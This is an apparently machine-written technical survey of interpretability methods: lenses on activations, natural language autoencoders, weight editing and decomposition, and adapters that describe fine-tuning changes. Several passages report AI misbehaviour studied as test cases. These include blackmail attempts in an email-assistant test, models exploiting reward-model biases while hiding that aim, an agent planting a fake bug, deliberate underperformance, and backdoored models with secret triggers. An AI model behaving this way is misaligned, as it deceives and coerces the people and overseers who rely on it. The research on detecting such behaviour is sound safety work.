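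The same kind of test gave a similar result when the model silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. Swapping the J-space part of a concept put the new item among the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest of the concept did so in 5%. This is less surprising than the reasoning results, because the lens finds directions by their effect on what the model says, and the model never says "spider" in the reasoning tests.

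### What works without it

Even a word that the lens reads correctly may play no part in the task. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks, even though the model did not use it to continue the passage.

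In other cases, the model uses information that the lens does not show. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke them at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not affect the line breaks. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65.

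To test the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed each activation's components along its ten strongest lens vectors, at every position and across a band of layers. They kept the components for the model's ten most likely next tokens so that the removal would not simply block the answer. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected. Summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, probably because the text then held intermediate results that the activations would otherwise have carried.

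Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) oversimplifies by listing recall of simple facts among the abilities that do not involve the J-space. Scores on open-ended trivia also fell well below Haiku 4.5's level, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions did not, so the effect may depend on whether the answer is already in the prompt.

The lens also revealed judgments that a model had not written down. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout before the model wrote anything. Without intervention, the model said the scenario was a test in 71% of runs and never attempted blackmail. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, it said so in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still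 refused to blackmail the executive in most runs, usually on ethical grounds, so recognising the test only partly explains its good behaviour.

In another case, researchers trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to hide this aim. At the start of the model's answers, the Jacobian lens showed the words "reward" and "bias", even for a question such as "What is 17 times 23?", while the logit lens showed neither.

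### Changing thoughts by training possible speech

If a model reasons with representations of things it could say, training it to say something different in a situation might change how it acts there, even if nobody asks it to speak. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers had Haiku 4.5 work on 10,000 tasks, stopped it partway through each one, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce the training answers, they gave the same model 20 principles from Anthropic's document describing how Claude should behave, and asked it to apply the relevant ones to the situation. They then removed the principles from the training examples and trained the model only on the text of these answers, not on how it completed the tasks.

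Neither test asked the model to reflect. One placed it in 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted a fake one, then asked for a progress report. The other used 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks. Another language model graded the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (deceptive). The researchers then repeated both tests after removing the lens directions for words about ethics and reflection that had become more prominent after training, 176 in the first test and 63 in the second.

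| Model | Fake bug | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Original, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Trained | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Trained, directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the directions reversed most of the improvement and had no effect on the original model. This is good evidence that the training worked through these representations. The second result is less clear because removing the directions made the trained model worse by 0.18 but also made the original worse by 0.10, and much of the improvement remained. The training therefore probably also changed something that the chosen words do not capture.

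### What the lens misses

The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so it has no single direction for a concept that takes several tokens. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues also tried a template lens, which covers about 12,700 whole words. For each word, it averages the activations at the end of passages that lead up to that word, then adjusts the average to make it more distinct from the others. With these directions, they could swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change the composer's nationality from Russian to German. But the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes skips to the answer in early layers.

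A list of words also leaves out the relations between them. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" all appear, a reader cannot tell from the list whether the model has linked the number to the legs.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Either these layers contain little that the model could put into words, or they store such content in a form that the lens cannot read. To look for a change at this boundary without using the lens, the researchers fed the model blends of two country names, such as 60% of one input vector and 40% of the other. In early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, they moved sharply toward one country or the other. The model's processing does change near the boundary, but the experiment does not show whether earlier layers contain words that the lens misses.

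A word may also appear in the readout just because the prompt mentioned it. When the researchers mentioned a concept and then had the model copy an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the readout in most trials. Telling the model to concentrate on the concept made only a modest difference, and telling it not to think about the concept did little to suppress it. Anyone monitoring a model for words such as "fraud" would need to check whether they came from the prompt.

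The number of words in the readout can also mislead. Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 lens vectors are typically active at once. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available for report and reasoning in the brain. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that 25 may be too high, because several output tokens can describe the same object or scene. In further tests that support this, the model read a list of unrelated words, and only about six were in the readout at any moment, with only one or two in a single layer.

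In the same collection of commentaries, Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model. The replication matters because outsiders cannot inspect Claude's activations.

### Describing an activation in sentences

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models for this, both starting as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one of its input tokens and writes a description z. The reconstructor receives only that description and produces a vector ĥ. Training tries to minimise the squared distance

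‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to better reconstructions. A penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point.

At first, the verbalizer produces nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be processing at the end of each text. After this training, the reconstructions explain about 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%.

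The descriptions can suggest explanations that a researcher would not have thought to test with a probe. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian even before the user's message mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

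### Does a good reconstruction mean a true description?

The two models could develop a private code. In early runs without the initial training on summaries, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. To check for a subtler code in the final system, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was probably in the text's ordinary meaning.

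But a readable description can still be wrong. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the verbalizer's description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Such false claims were common and did not become rarer as the reconstructions improved. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

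False claims can help reconstruction. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text did not mention. A related name may lead the reconstructor to nearly the right vector, so training may do little to discourage the mistake. Deleting false claims hurt reconstruction more when the claims were related to the text. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true.

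The score also weights all variance equally. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, the part of an activation that mattered most for multi-step reasoning accounted for less than a tenth of the variance, so a reconstruction that explains 80% of the variance could in principle omit that part entirely.

A more direct test is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Opus 4.6 completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. When they added the difference with enough strength, "mouse" and "house"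 became the most common endings, but the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

The descriptions also tracked whether the model believed it was being tested, which researchers could influence but not observe directly. According to Anthropic, the descriptions showed signs of this belief on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. The rate rose when researchers steered the model toward the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as literal measures of belief. They sampled only 50 tokens per conversation, and in the blackmail test this method detected awareness of being tested less often than the model expressed it openly.

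The verbalizer's descriptions may also draw on knowledge already in its weights. In one experiment, an AI agent had to discover why a model with a hidden aim of pleasing reward models behaved strangely. Anthropic reports that when the agent could not search the training data, it succeeded 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the model with the hidden aim, so its weights already contained knowledge of that aim. This may not matter to an auditor, but it makes it harder to tell how much of a description came from the activation.

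The method also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The verbalizer then writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. The Jacobian lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer before the usual readout, so it is better suited to scanning long texts for passages to describe more fully.

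### Words for parts of a picture

Many vision-language models consist of an image encoder, a language model and a small network that connects them. The connecting network turns the encoder's output for each patch of the image into a vector, called a visual token, that the language model can process like a word. The logit lens produces few sensible words for visual tokens, particularly in early layers.

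Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, suspected that the problem was what visual tokens were being compared with. The logit lens compares them with the model's output vocabulary, and a similar method, the embedding lens, compares them with the vectors for isolated input words. LatentLens compares them with activations for words in context. The researchers run about three million image captions through the language model and store the words' activations at eight layers. For each visual token, they then find the stored activations with the highest cosine similarity. A patch showing a clock tower might match the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

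LatentLens was tested on 15 models. In nine, only the connecting network was trained, while the encoder and the language model were left unchanged; the other six were existing models. GPT-5 was given each patch with the five closest words and judged whether any of them fitted. Its judgments agreed substantially with those of people on 1,020 examples. On average, it found a fitting word for 68% of visual tokens with LatentLens, compared with 32% for the embedding lens and 24% for the logit lens.

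The logit lens fails partly because it gives a likely next word. For a picture of the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens gave continuations such as "potato". Another reason is that visual tokens at the input often resembled text activations from the middle of the language model, around layers 8 to 16, more than those from the first layers. The connecting network had apparently learned to produce representations closer to a word's meaning in context than to its context-free meaning.

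LatentLens scored lower on some of the existing models, with averages as low as 33–35% for two of the larger ones. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the low scores to a few stored activations that were the closest match for most visual tokens, whatever the picture showed. Rescaling each dimension removed these "hubs" and raised the scores to about 50–80% across the layers.

The test for a fitting word was generous, since one match among five was enough and a word could count if it described something elsewhere in the picture. The captions also describe photographs, which may have made suitable words easier to find. But the other two lenses were judged by the same test, so its generosity alone does not explain the gap between the lenses. Krojer and colleagues did not change any visual tokens to see whether the words they found affect the model's answers.

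*Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model* includes an exploratory test of the Jacobian lens on objects that a model falsely reports. When asked whether there was a lamp in each of 39 pictures without one, LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older vision-language model, answered "yes" every time. In the lens's output at the visual tokens, the words for objects in the picture had a median rank of 16 out of 32,000, while "lamp" had a median rank of 111. Absent objects that the question did not mention ranked around 430. When asked to choose between a lamp and an object in the picture, the model chose correctly in 75 of 78 trials. It could evidently use the visual information, but tended to say "yes" when asked about one object.

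The logit lens also separated present objects from absent ones, so this result reflects the model more than the Jacobian lens. Editing the activations gave some evidence that the model uses these directions. When "dog" was swapped for "cat" in the activations, the model described a Dalmatian as a cat with black and white spots.

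## Can what is stored in the weights be read and edited?

An edit to a model's weights is permanent, whereas an edit to its activations works only while someone keeps applying it. A weight edit also affects every other input that uses those weights, so anyone making one needs to know what else the weights do.

### Facts as entries in a memory

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. In its basic form, the feed-forward part computes

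FF(x) = V · f(Kx),

where x is a vector from the residual stream, K and V are weight matrices and f is a function such as ReLU. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that this works like a memory. Each row of K is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and the corresponding column of V is a value that the layer adds to the residual stream when the key responds. Attention also has keys and values, but the model computes those from the context, while these are fixed weights. Geva and colleagues found that people could recognise patterns in the texts that activated a key most. In the upper layers, the values tended to favour words that were likely to come next after those patterns.

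A year later, Meng and colleagues looked for where a model retrieves a single fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the first run, they store the model's normal activations. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one stored activation. That activation's score is the resulting increase in the probability of "Seattle". If the noise lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1 and the restored activation raises it to 0.5, the score is 0.4. For feed-forward layers, the highest scores were in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name.

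Meng and colleagues then edited facts at that point with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats V as a table that turns an input vector k into an output Vk. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, they average the vectors k that occur at the end of "Eiffel Tower" in different texts, which gives k\*. They then search for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Rome", and change the matrix to

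V′ = V + (v\* − Vk\*) · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The new matrix maps k\* exactly to v\*. C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, and using it reduces the change along directions that common inputs use.

ROME's successful edits are not evidence that tracing found where the model keeps its facts. In 2023, Hase and colleagues edited the same facts at many different layers and found that tracing scores were almost useless for predicting which layer was best to edit. All layers add to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what another layer retrieves. Tracing may still be right about where the original model retrieves a fact.

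Edits also have side effects. Meng and colleagues checked that their edits carried over to paraphrases and did not affect other subjects. Cohen and colleagues (2023) found that edited models often failed to update related facts consistently. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that models edited many times with ROME or a related method gradually forgot earlier edits and then abruptly lost general abilities. Some single ROME edits also broke a model, but the same group traced those failures to an irregularity in the original code, and a corrected version avoided them.

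### Splitting a matrix into parts

ROME changes what a matrix does with one input but doesn't explain what the matrix does with other inputs. Parameter decomposition tries to explain the whole matrix by splitting it into simple parts, only a few of which matter for any one input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applies a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) to a complete language model.

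Each part is a rank-one matrix, which is the product uvᵀ of two vectors. Given an input x, it reads the number v·x and writes that multiple of u. VPD expresses every weight matrix as a sum of such parts,

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

where Δ is whatever the parts fail to reproduce. Including Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the parts can work on features in superposition.

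Take a matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). One way to split it is:

- Part 1 reads along v₁ = (1, 0) and writes along u₁ = (2, 1).
- Part 2 reads along v₂ = (0, 1) and writes along u₂ = (1, 3).

On the input (3, 0), part 1 reads 3 and writes (6, 3), while part 2 reads 0 and writes nothing, so the full matrix also outputs (6, 3). We can therefore drop part 2 or halve its strength without changing the output for this input. On the input (0, 2), we can drop part 1 instead, and on (3, 2) we need both parts.

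The same matrix can be split in other ways. For example, one part could read along (1, 1) and write along (1.5, 2), while another reads along (1, −1) and writes along (0.5, −1). These also add up to W. But on the input (3, 0), both parts read 3, and we have to add their outputs, (4.5, 6) and (1.5, −3), to get (6, 3). If most inputs lie along one axis or the other, the first split explains each of those inputs with one part, while the second needs two, so VPD looks for splits like the first.

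### Removing the rest in any combination

To find out which parts matter, Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network that gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token of a text. During training, they multiply each part by a strength

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A part with g = 1 always stays at full strength. A part with g = 0 can have any strength, from completely absent to completely present. The training penalises high importance values, and it also penalises any difference between the output of the altered network and that of the original.

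Setting r to zero everywhere, which removes all the unimportant parts together, would be easier but is too weak a test. A decomposition could have one part for every training text, each made to reproduce the right output for that text alone. If only the part for the current text counts as important, removing all the others gives a perfect result, even though the parts form a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the network works. Switching some of the others back on would ruin the output and expose the problem. The weaker test can also miss parts that cancel out. If one part adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score. VPD should therefore count both as important.

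Nobody can test every combination. Even if 20 unimportant parts could each only be on or off, there would be over a million combinations, and random sampling would probably miss a single harmful one. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore choose some values of r at random and search for others that do the most damage. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) had introduced a method a year earlier that used only random values, and the search is the main change from it.

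The 2026 version also penalises parts that are important on many tokens, because one rank-one part can otherwise combine unrelated functions, such as one for positive readings and one for negative readings. It predicts importance from activations throughout the network, while the 2025 method used a tiny network for each part that received only that part's reading. The 2025 method needed much less memory than its predecessor, in which every part took up as much memory as the entire network, but it had been demonstrated only on toy models whose mechanisms were already known.

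Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted the stochastic method to GPT-2 small to look for stored facts. They decomposed the model on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and found 96 active parts. In the first feed-forward layer, two parts were active only for Bryant's name and one only for "Woods". Suppressing these directions in the original model made it much less likely to predict the right sport, with little effect on other examples. For Bryant, the effect was largest when they suppressed a part on both his first and last names.

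Christensen and Smith suggest that some facts originate in this first layer, much earlier than Meng and colleagues' tracing indicated. They also report that the edited model still completes "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods", and conclude that they removed only the link from athlete to sport. But that prompt doesn't contain his name, so removing a part that identifies Woods in general could give the same result. Asking the edited model for other facts about him would be a better test. A decomposition that has to explain only two sentences can also produce a new, smaller circuit instead of recovering the original one. Christensen and Smith discourage this by replacing only some layers at a time during training.

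### A language model in 10,000 parts

For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on a large text collection. They gave its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices 38,912 possible parts. About 10,000 of these remained in use after training, and an average of 205 of those (2.1%) were important at any one token.

To see how much of the model these parts reproduce, the researchers measured its loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. They also found the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

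| Parts in use (without Δ) | Loss | Equivalent share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

A small rise in loss therefore corresponds to a lot of lost training. The result still compares well with that of a sparse autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 and recovered 10%, though the two models are too different for a strict comparison.

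The parts do not fully meet the requirement that any combination of unimportant ones can be removed. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, where 0 is a perfect match, and after 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness is desirable, because a thorough search can find combinations in which tiny amounts of interference from truly inactive parts add up. They do not know how much robustness is enough.

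They also compared VPD with transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using a few active features from a long list. For a given number of active units, VPD damaged the model's predictions less, under three ways of counting units. VPD had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer. When the researchers trained both on the same objective, VPD no longer did better in every case, but it did better than the transcoders when evaluated on an objective not used in training.

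Transcoders and VPD differ more clearly in how they respond to added capacity. Given a longer list of features, transcoders tend to split broad features into narrower ones, so the number of features depends partly on the list length the researcher chooses. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased VPD's capacity eightfold, it still used 6,500–7,000 parts. The number of parts is therefore not an artefact of the capacity, though this does not prove that they are the network's true parts.

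To test whether the parts were interpretable, they gave a language model several texts on which a part was important and one on which it was not, and asked the model to find the odd one out. Once they ignored importance values below 0.1, VPD parts scored about as well as ordinary transcoders' features.

### Attention spread over several heads

Researchers often study attention one head at a time, but several heads can share a computation. VPD decomposes the matrices for all the heads in a layer jointly, so a single part can span several heads.

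When the query and key matrices are both sums of parts, a head's attention score is a sum over pairs of a query part c and a key part d. In a given head, each pair contributes

(v_c · x) × (u_c · u_d) × (v_d · y),

where x and y are the vectors at the attending and attended positions. (The model also rotates u_c and u_d by an amount that depends on the distance between the positions.) Suppose the query part reads 2 and the key part reads 3. If u_c · u_d is 0.5 in one head and 0.1 in another, the same pair adds 3 to the score in the first head and 0.6 in the second.

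In the model's second layer, one such pair directs attention to the last few tokens. Both parts are important on nearly every token. Their effect is strongest in one head, but they also act in others. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query part made no noticeable difference. The same query part also pairs with a key part for punctuation, line breaks and similar tokens, and this pair directs attention to boundaries further back in the text.

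Another query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It responds strongly in both "she is" and "it is", but usually matters only in "it is", because the key parts it pairs with respond to words like "it" and "there". A part can therefore be very active without affecting anything. The detector is also crude and sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### One pronoun, 150 parts

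Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the model completes "The princess lost" with "her", which it predicts with a probability of 0.586. They recalculated the importance values to preserve only this prediction, again testing against harmful combinations, and 150 parts remained.

The two strongest influences on the prediction "her" come from separate pathways. One begins at "princess" in the first feed-forward layer, and attention in the last layer then carries information about the female subject to "lost". Removing one part at the end of this pathway changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other pathway responds to the verb "lost" and makes pronouns in general more likely.

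When the researchers tested the parts only with all the others absent, they could reduce the 150 parts to six. These six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the original model, and they also worked for "The lady lost". But when a search chose strengths for the other parts that would make "her" less likely, its probability fell below 0.0005. The same kind of test with the 150 parts lowered it only to 0.443. The six parts are enough to produce the word on their own, but the full model also needs parts that suppress competing predictions.

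This result also matters beyond parameter decomposition, because many circuit studies check only that their circuit works when everything outside it is removed. In a second example, the model predicted the closing bracket ">" after the text "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant attention outputs from its second layer lowered this to 0.015. When the researchers removed the same outputs from a network reduced to its important parts, the probability stayed close to 1, so someone testing only the reduced network would wrongly conclude that this layer didn't matter.

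The graphs still leave out much of the computation. They use derivatives to show how strongly one part influences another for a particular text, but they don't show the function that connects them. For example, when attention is already close to its maximum, a derivative can be tiny even though removing the earlier part would have a large effect.

### Rewriting a part by hand

If a part does one thing, changing what it writes should change that one thing and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)". They found six parts in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon and rarely to the same character elsewhere. In one of these parts, they kept the reading direction v and replaced the writing direction u with a multiple of the direction for the token "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, like ":o".

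Like ROME, this edit makes a rank-one change to a matrix. But ROME calculates its reading direction from the subject of the new fact, while here the researchers chose a part whose function they had already studied.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the manual edit with a LoRA change trained to produce the same emoticons while leaving other predictions alone. With only 10 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit on the 20 tokens before and after an emoticon, but more on text in general. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both. They say they deliberately picked a task with a few specialised parts, so the experiment shows only that such an edit can work. Manual editing could be useful when there are few examples to train on, or when someone needs to understand exactly what changed.

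### Sparse factors, and the distance to large models

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, use a cheaper approach. They approximate a matrix as a product of two matrices,

W ≈ AB,

in which most entries are zero. Each of the units between A and B reads from a few input coordinates and writes to a few output coordinates. An optimisation procedure fits the nonzero entries to the matrix's outputs on a small sample of text, without training a network to predict importance. A version that uses no text at all stays closer to the original weights, but at high sparsity it does more harm to the model's predictions.

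When Yan and colleagues replaced single matrices in GPT-2 small and several Qwen models, this method preserved the models' predictions as well as transcoders did, with less than 1% of the data. It also needed fewer connections to reproduce a behaviour. Counting connections favours a method designed to make them sparse, but it usually needed fewer units too. The circuit comparison with VPD is less informative because it used a modified version of VPD. The original procedure did not preserve predictions well enough on single matrices.

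They also replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small. The errors accumulated, giving a loss of 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries reduced the loss to 3.44. A model trained from the start with mostly zero weights reached 3.45, using about 140 times as many tokens.

Yan and colleagues also tried one edit, using the reading direction of a single unit to raise the score of "down" relative to "left" by 0.216 on the prompt "The opposite of up is". The edit affected seven unrelated prompts less than a LoRA edit of similar strength did, but the increase was small, and seven prompts can't rule out side effects elsewhere. Unlike VPD, their method does not train the units to be removable in any combination, and Yan and colleagues warn against treating every unit as independent.

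The largest model in these experiments was Qwen3.5-27B, in which only one matrix was replaced. The largest language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed in full has 67 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of an open model with 70 billion. Even in that small model, they examined only a few behaviours by hand. They propose automating this work and decomposing a model only for the texts relevant to a particular question, which might take much less compute.

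### Training a model to describe its own changes

People often want to know what a particular round of fine-tuning changed. They may have the model from before and after, but not the training data. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives the exact change, but as millions or billions of numbers.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a model to put this change into words. They first make many fine-tuned versions Mᵢ of one model, each with a known change yᵢ. They then train a single LoRA adapter A to minimise the average of

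−log p(yᵢ | question, Mᵢ + A).

Once someone adds A to a new fine-tuned version, that version should answer the question about itself. Generating the training set is practical because fine-tuning one version of a model with 4 billion parameters took about 29 seconds on a high-end graphics processor and cost less than two cents.

In their main test, each version had a hidden topic that appeared only after a secret code. For example, one version brought up the NBA if a message began with "Your SEP code is 432", followed by any other digits, and otherwise behaved normally. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on 100 others with new topics. Another language model scored the answers from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical).

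| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the topic | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Ask 20 varied questions | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| Ask 20 varied questions, with the secret code | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| Add the trained adapter, without the code | 4.76 | 4.82 |

The adapter did as well as questioning by someone who already knew the code. It also worked when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger, scoring 4.58 to 4.66 on Qwen. When fine-tuning had updated all the weights instead of making only a rank-one change, the score stayed at 4.58 for Gemma but fell to 2.75 for Qwen.

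The same approach could recover a headline from a model trained on 100 news stories about one event, even though none of the stories contained the headline. But an adapter trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 on headlines with the Qwen model, and one trained on headlines scored 1.22 on hidden topics. Goel and colleagues attribute these low scores to the narrow training data.

The adapter also failed to find the secret codes. When trained to report the three digits, it got none of 100 right in any of five models, which is consistent with guessing. The researchers suggest that the model can name a topic by producing something it has learned to say, but to name the code it must work backwards through the circuit that detects the code. Similarly, a program can check a password without making it easy to recover. An auditor using this method may therefore find a hidden behaviour but not its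 trigger.

It is also unclear whether the adapter reads the weights directly. The altered weights change the activations, and the adapter may have learned to interpret those instead, a possibility Goel and colleagues leave open.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, found much better transfer than Goel and colleagues did, using a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and more varied training. The behaviours they fine-tuned into versions of the model included role-plays, odd habits, hidden triggers and deliberate underperformance. A second round of training taught the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to the size of the model.

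In a test of the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models whose makers had given them hidden behaviours and trained them not to disclose them, an AI agent investigated each model and made 10 guesses about its hidden behaviour. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that examines the model's internals.

Other tests show what such descriptions can miss:

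- Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter's answers revealed the willingness to comply in seven of them at least once, but never mentioned the cipher.
- A model trained to exploit biases in reward models admitted 16 of 52 such behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. It never stated the aim behind them.
- Two models deliberately underperformed on tests, and ten earlier methods had failed to detect this reliably. The adapter reported some form of underperformance in 33.0% of their answers, but also in 15.8% of answers from similar models that did not underperform.

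The adapter works best on changes that its base model did not already contain. It described hidden behaviours in 8–10% of answers when the base model already had them, compared with 22–26% when the researchers added the same behaviours later.

### A separate reader for weight updates

An adapter that always expects a change may describe one that isn't there. Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, criticise earlier methods for this and train their model to recognise when there is nothing to report. Their Reader starts as a copy of Qwen3-14B. To read an update Δθ, they add it to the Reader's own weights θ_R and ask a general question, such as what knowledge has just changed. Training adjusts θ_R to minimise

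−log p(k | question, θ_R + Δθ),

where k is the correct description. The question gives no hint of the content. In a quarter of the training cases, the researchers add either nothing or random noise, and the correct answer is that the Reader has found nothing new.

The training data contained 8,592 facts and 8,592 behaviours. Chen and colleagues kept a fact only if the model could not answer a question about it before the update but could afterwards, so a failed reading would not simply mean that the model had never learned it.

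The Reader performed poorly, producing a correct description at least once in 100 attempts for only 2% of new facts and 16% of new behaviours. Someone who didn't already know the answer would also have to pick the right description out of the 100. The task is harder than Goel and colleagues' because the Reader must state a specific fact or behaviour without being told which kind it is.

The Reader still extracts some information. With the right update in place, each token of the correct description was about 13% more likely than with another update of the same kind. Over 20 tokens, that would make the whole description about 12 times more likely. This is enough to favour one description over another, but rarely enough to generate the right one.

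Chen and colleagues therefore also use the Reader to edit models. They describe a desired change, such as having learned to refuse harmful requests, and calculate which changes to the Reader's weights would make that description more likely. Because the Reader began as a copy of Qwen3-14B, they can apply the result to the original model. In one experiment, they used this calculation to choose 0.5% of the rows in the model's weight matrices and set those rows to zero. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 57.9% to 64.1% when the description was about refusing more, and fell to 55.4% when it was about refusing less. Calculating the changes from the original model instead of the Reader did not separate the two aims, which suggests that the Reader's training supplied the useful information.

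In another experiment, they made small changes to selected rows, based on descriptions of better working habits. The score on a tool-use benchmark rose from 41.69% to 44.60%, while putting the description in the prompt gave 42.75%. In mathematics, the edit roughly doubled how often the model used phrases that signal backtracking, from 0.33 to 0.69 per 1,000 tokens. Accuracy hardly changed, with one more correct answer out of 500 on the harder of two benchmarks.

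## What does a model build from its context, and how can that state be read or changed?

Models carry information forward from their context in two main forms. A transformer's key-value cache grows with the text, because every attention layer adds a key and a value for each new token. Recurrent models, including linear attention and state-space models such as the Mamba family, keep a state that stays the same size however long the text is. According to *SketchSSM* (2026), recent hybrid models mix recurrent layers with fewer attention layers, which limits the growth of the cache but still lets the model look up individual tokens.

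### Two pairs in one matrix

In its simplest form, linear attention turns each key k and value v into a matrix, the outer product kvᵀ, and adds it to the state S. To retrieve something, the model multiplies the state by a query q:

S = k₁v₁ᵀ + k₂v₂ᵀ + …,  output = Sᵀq = (q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + …

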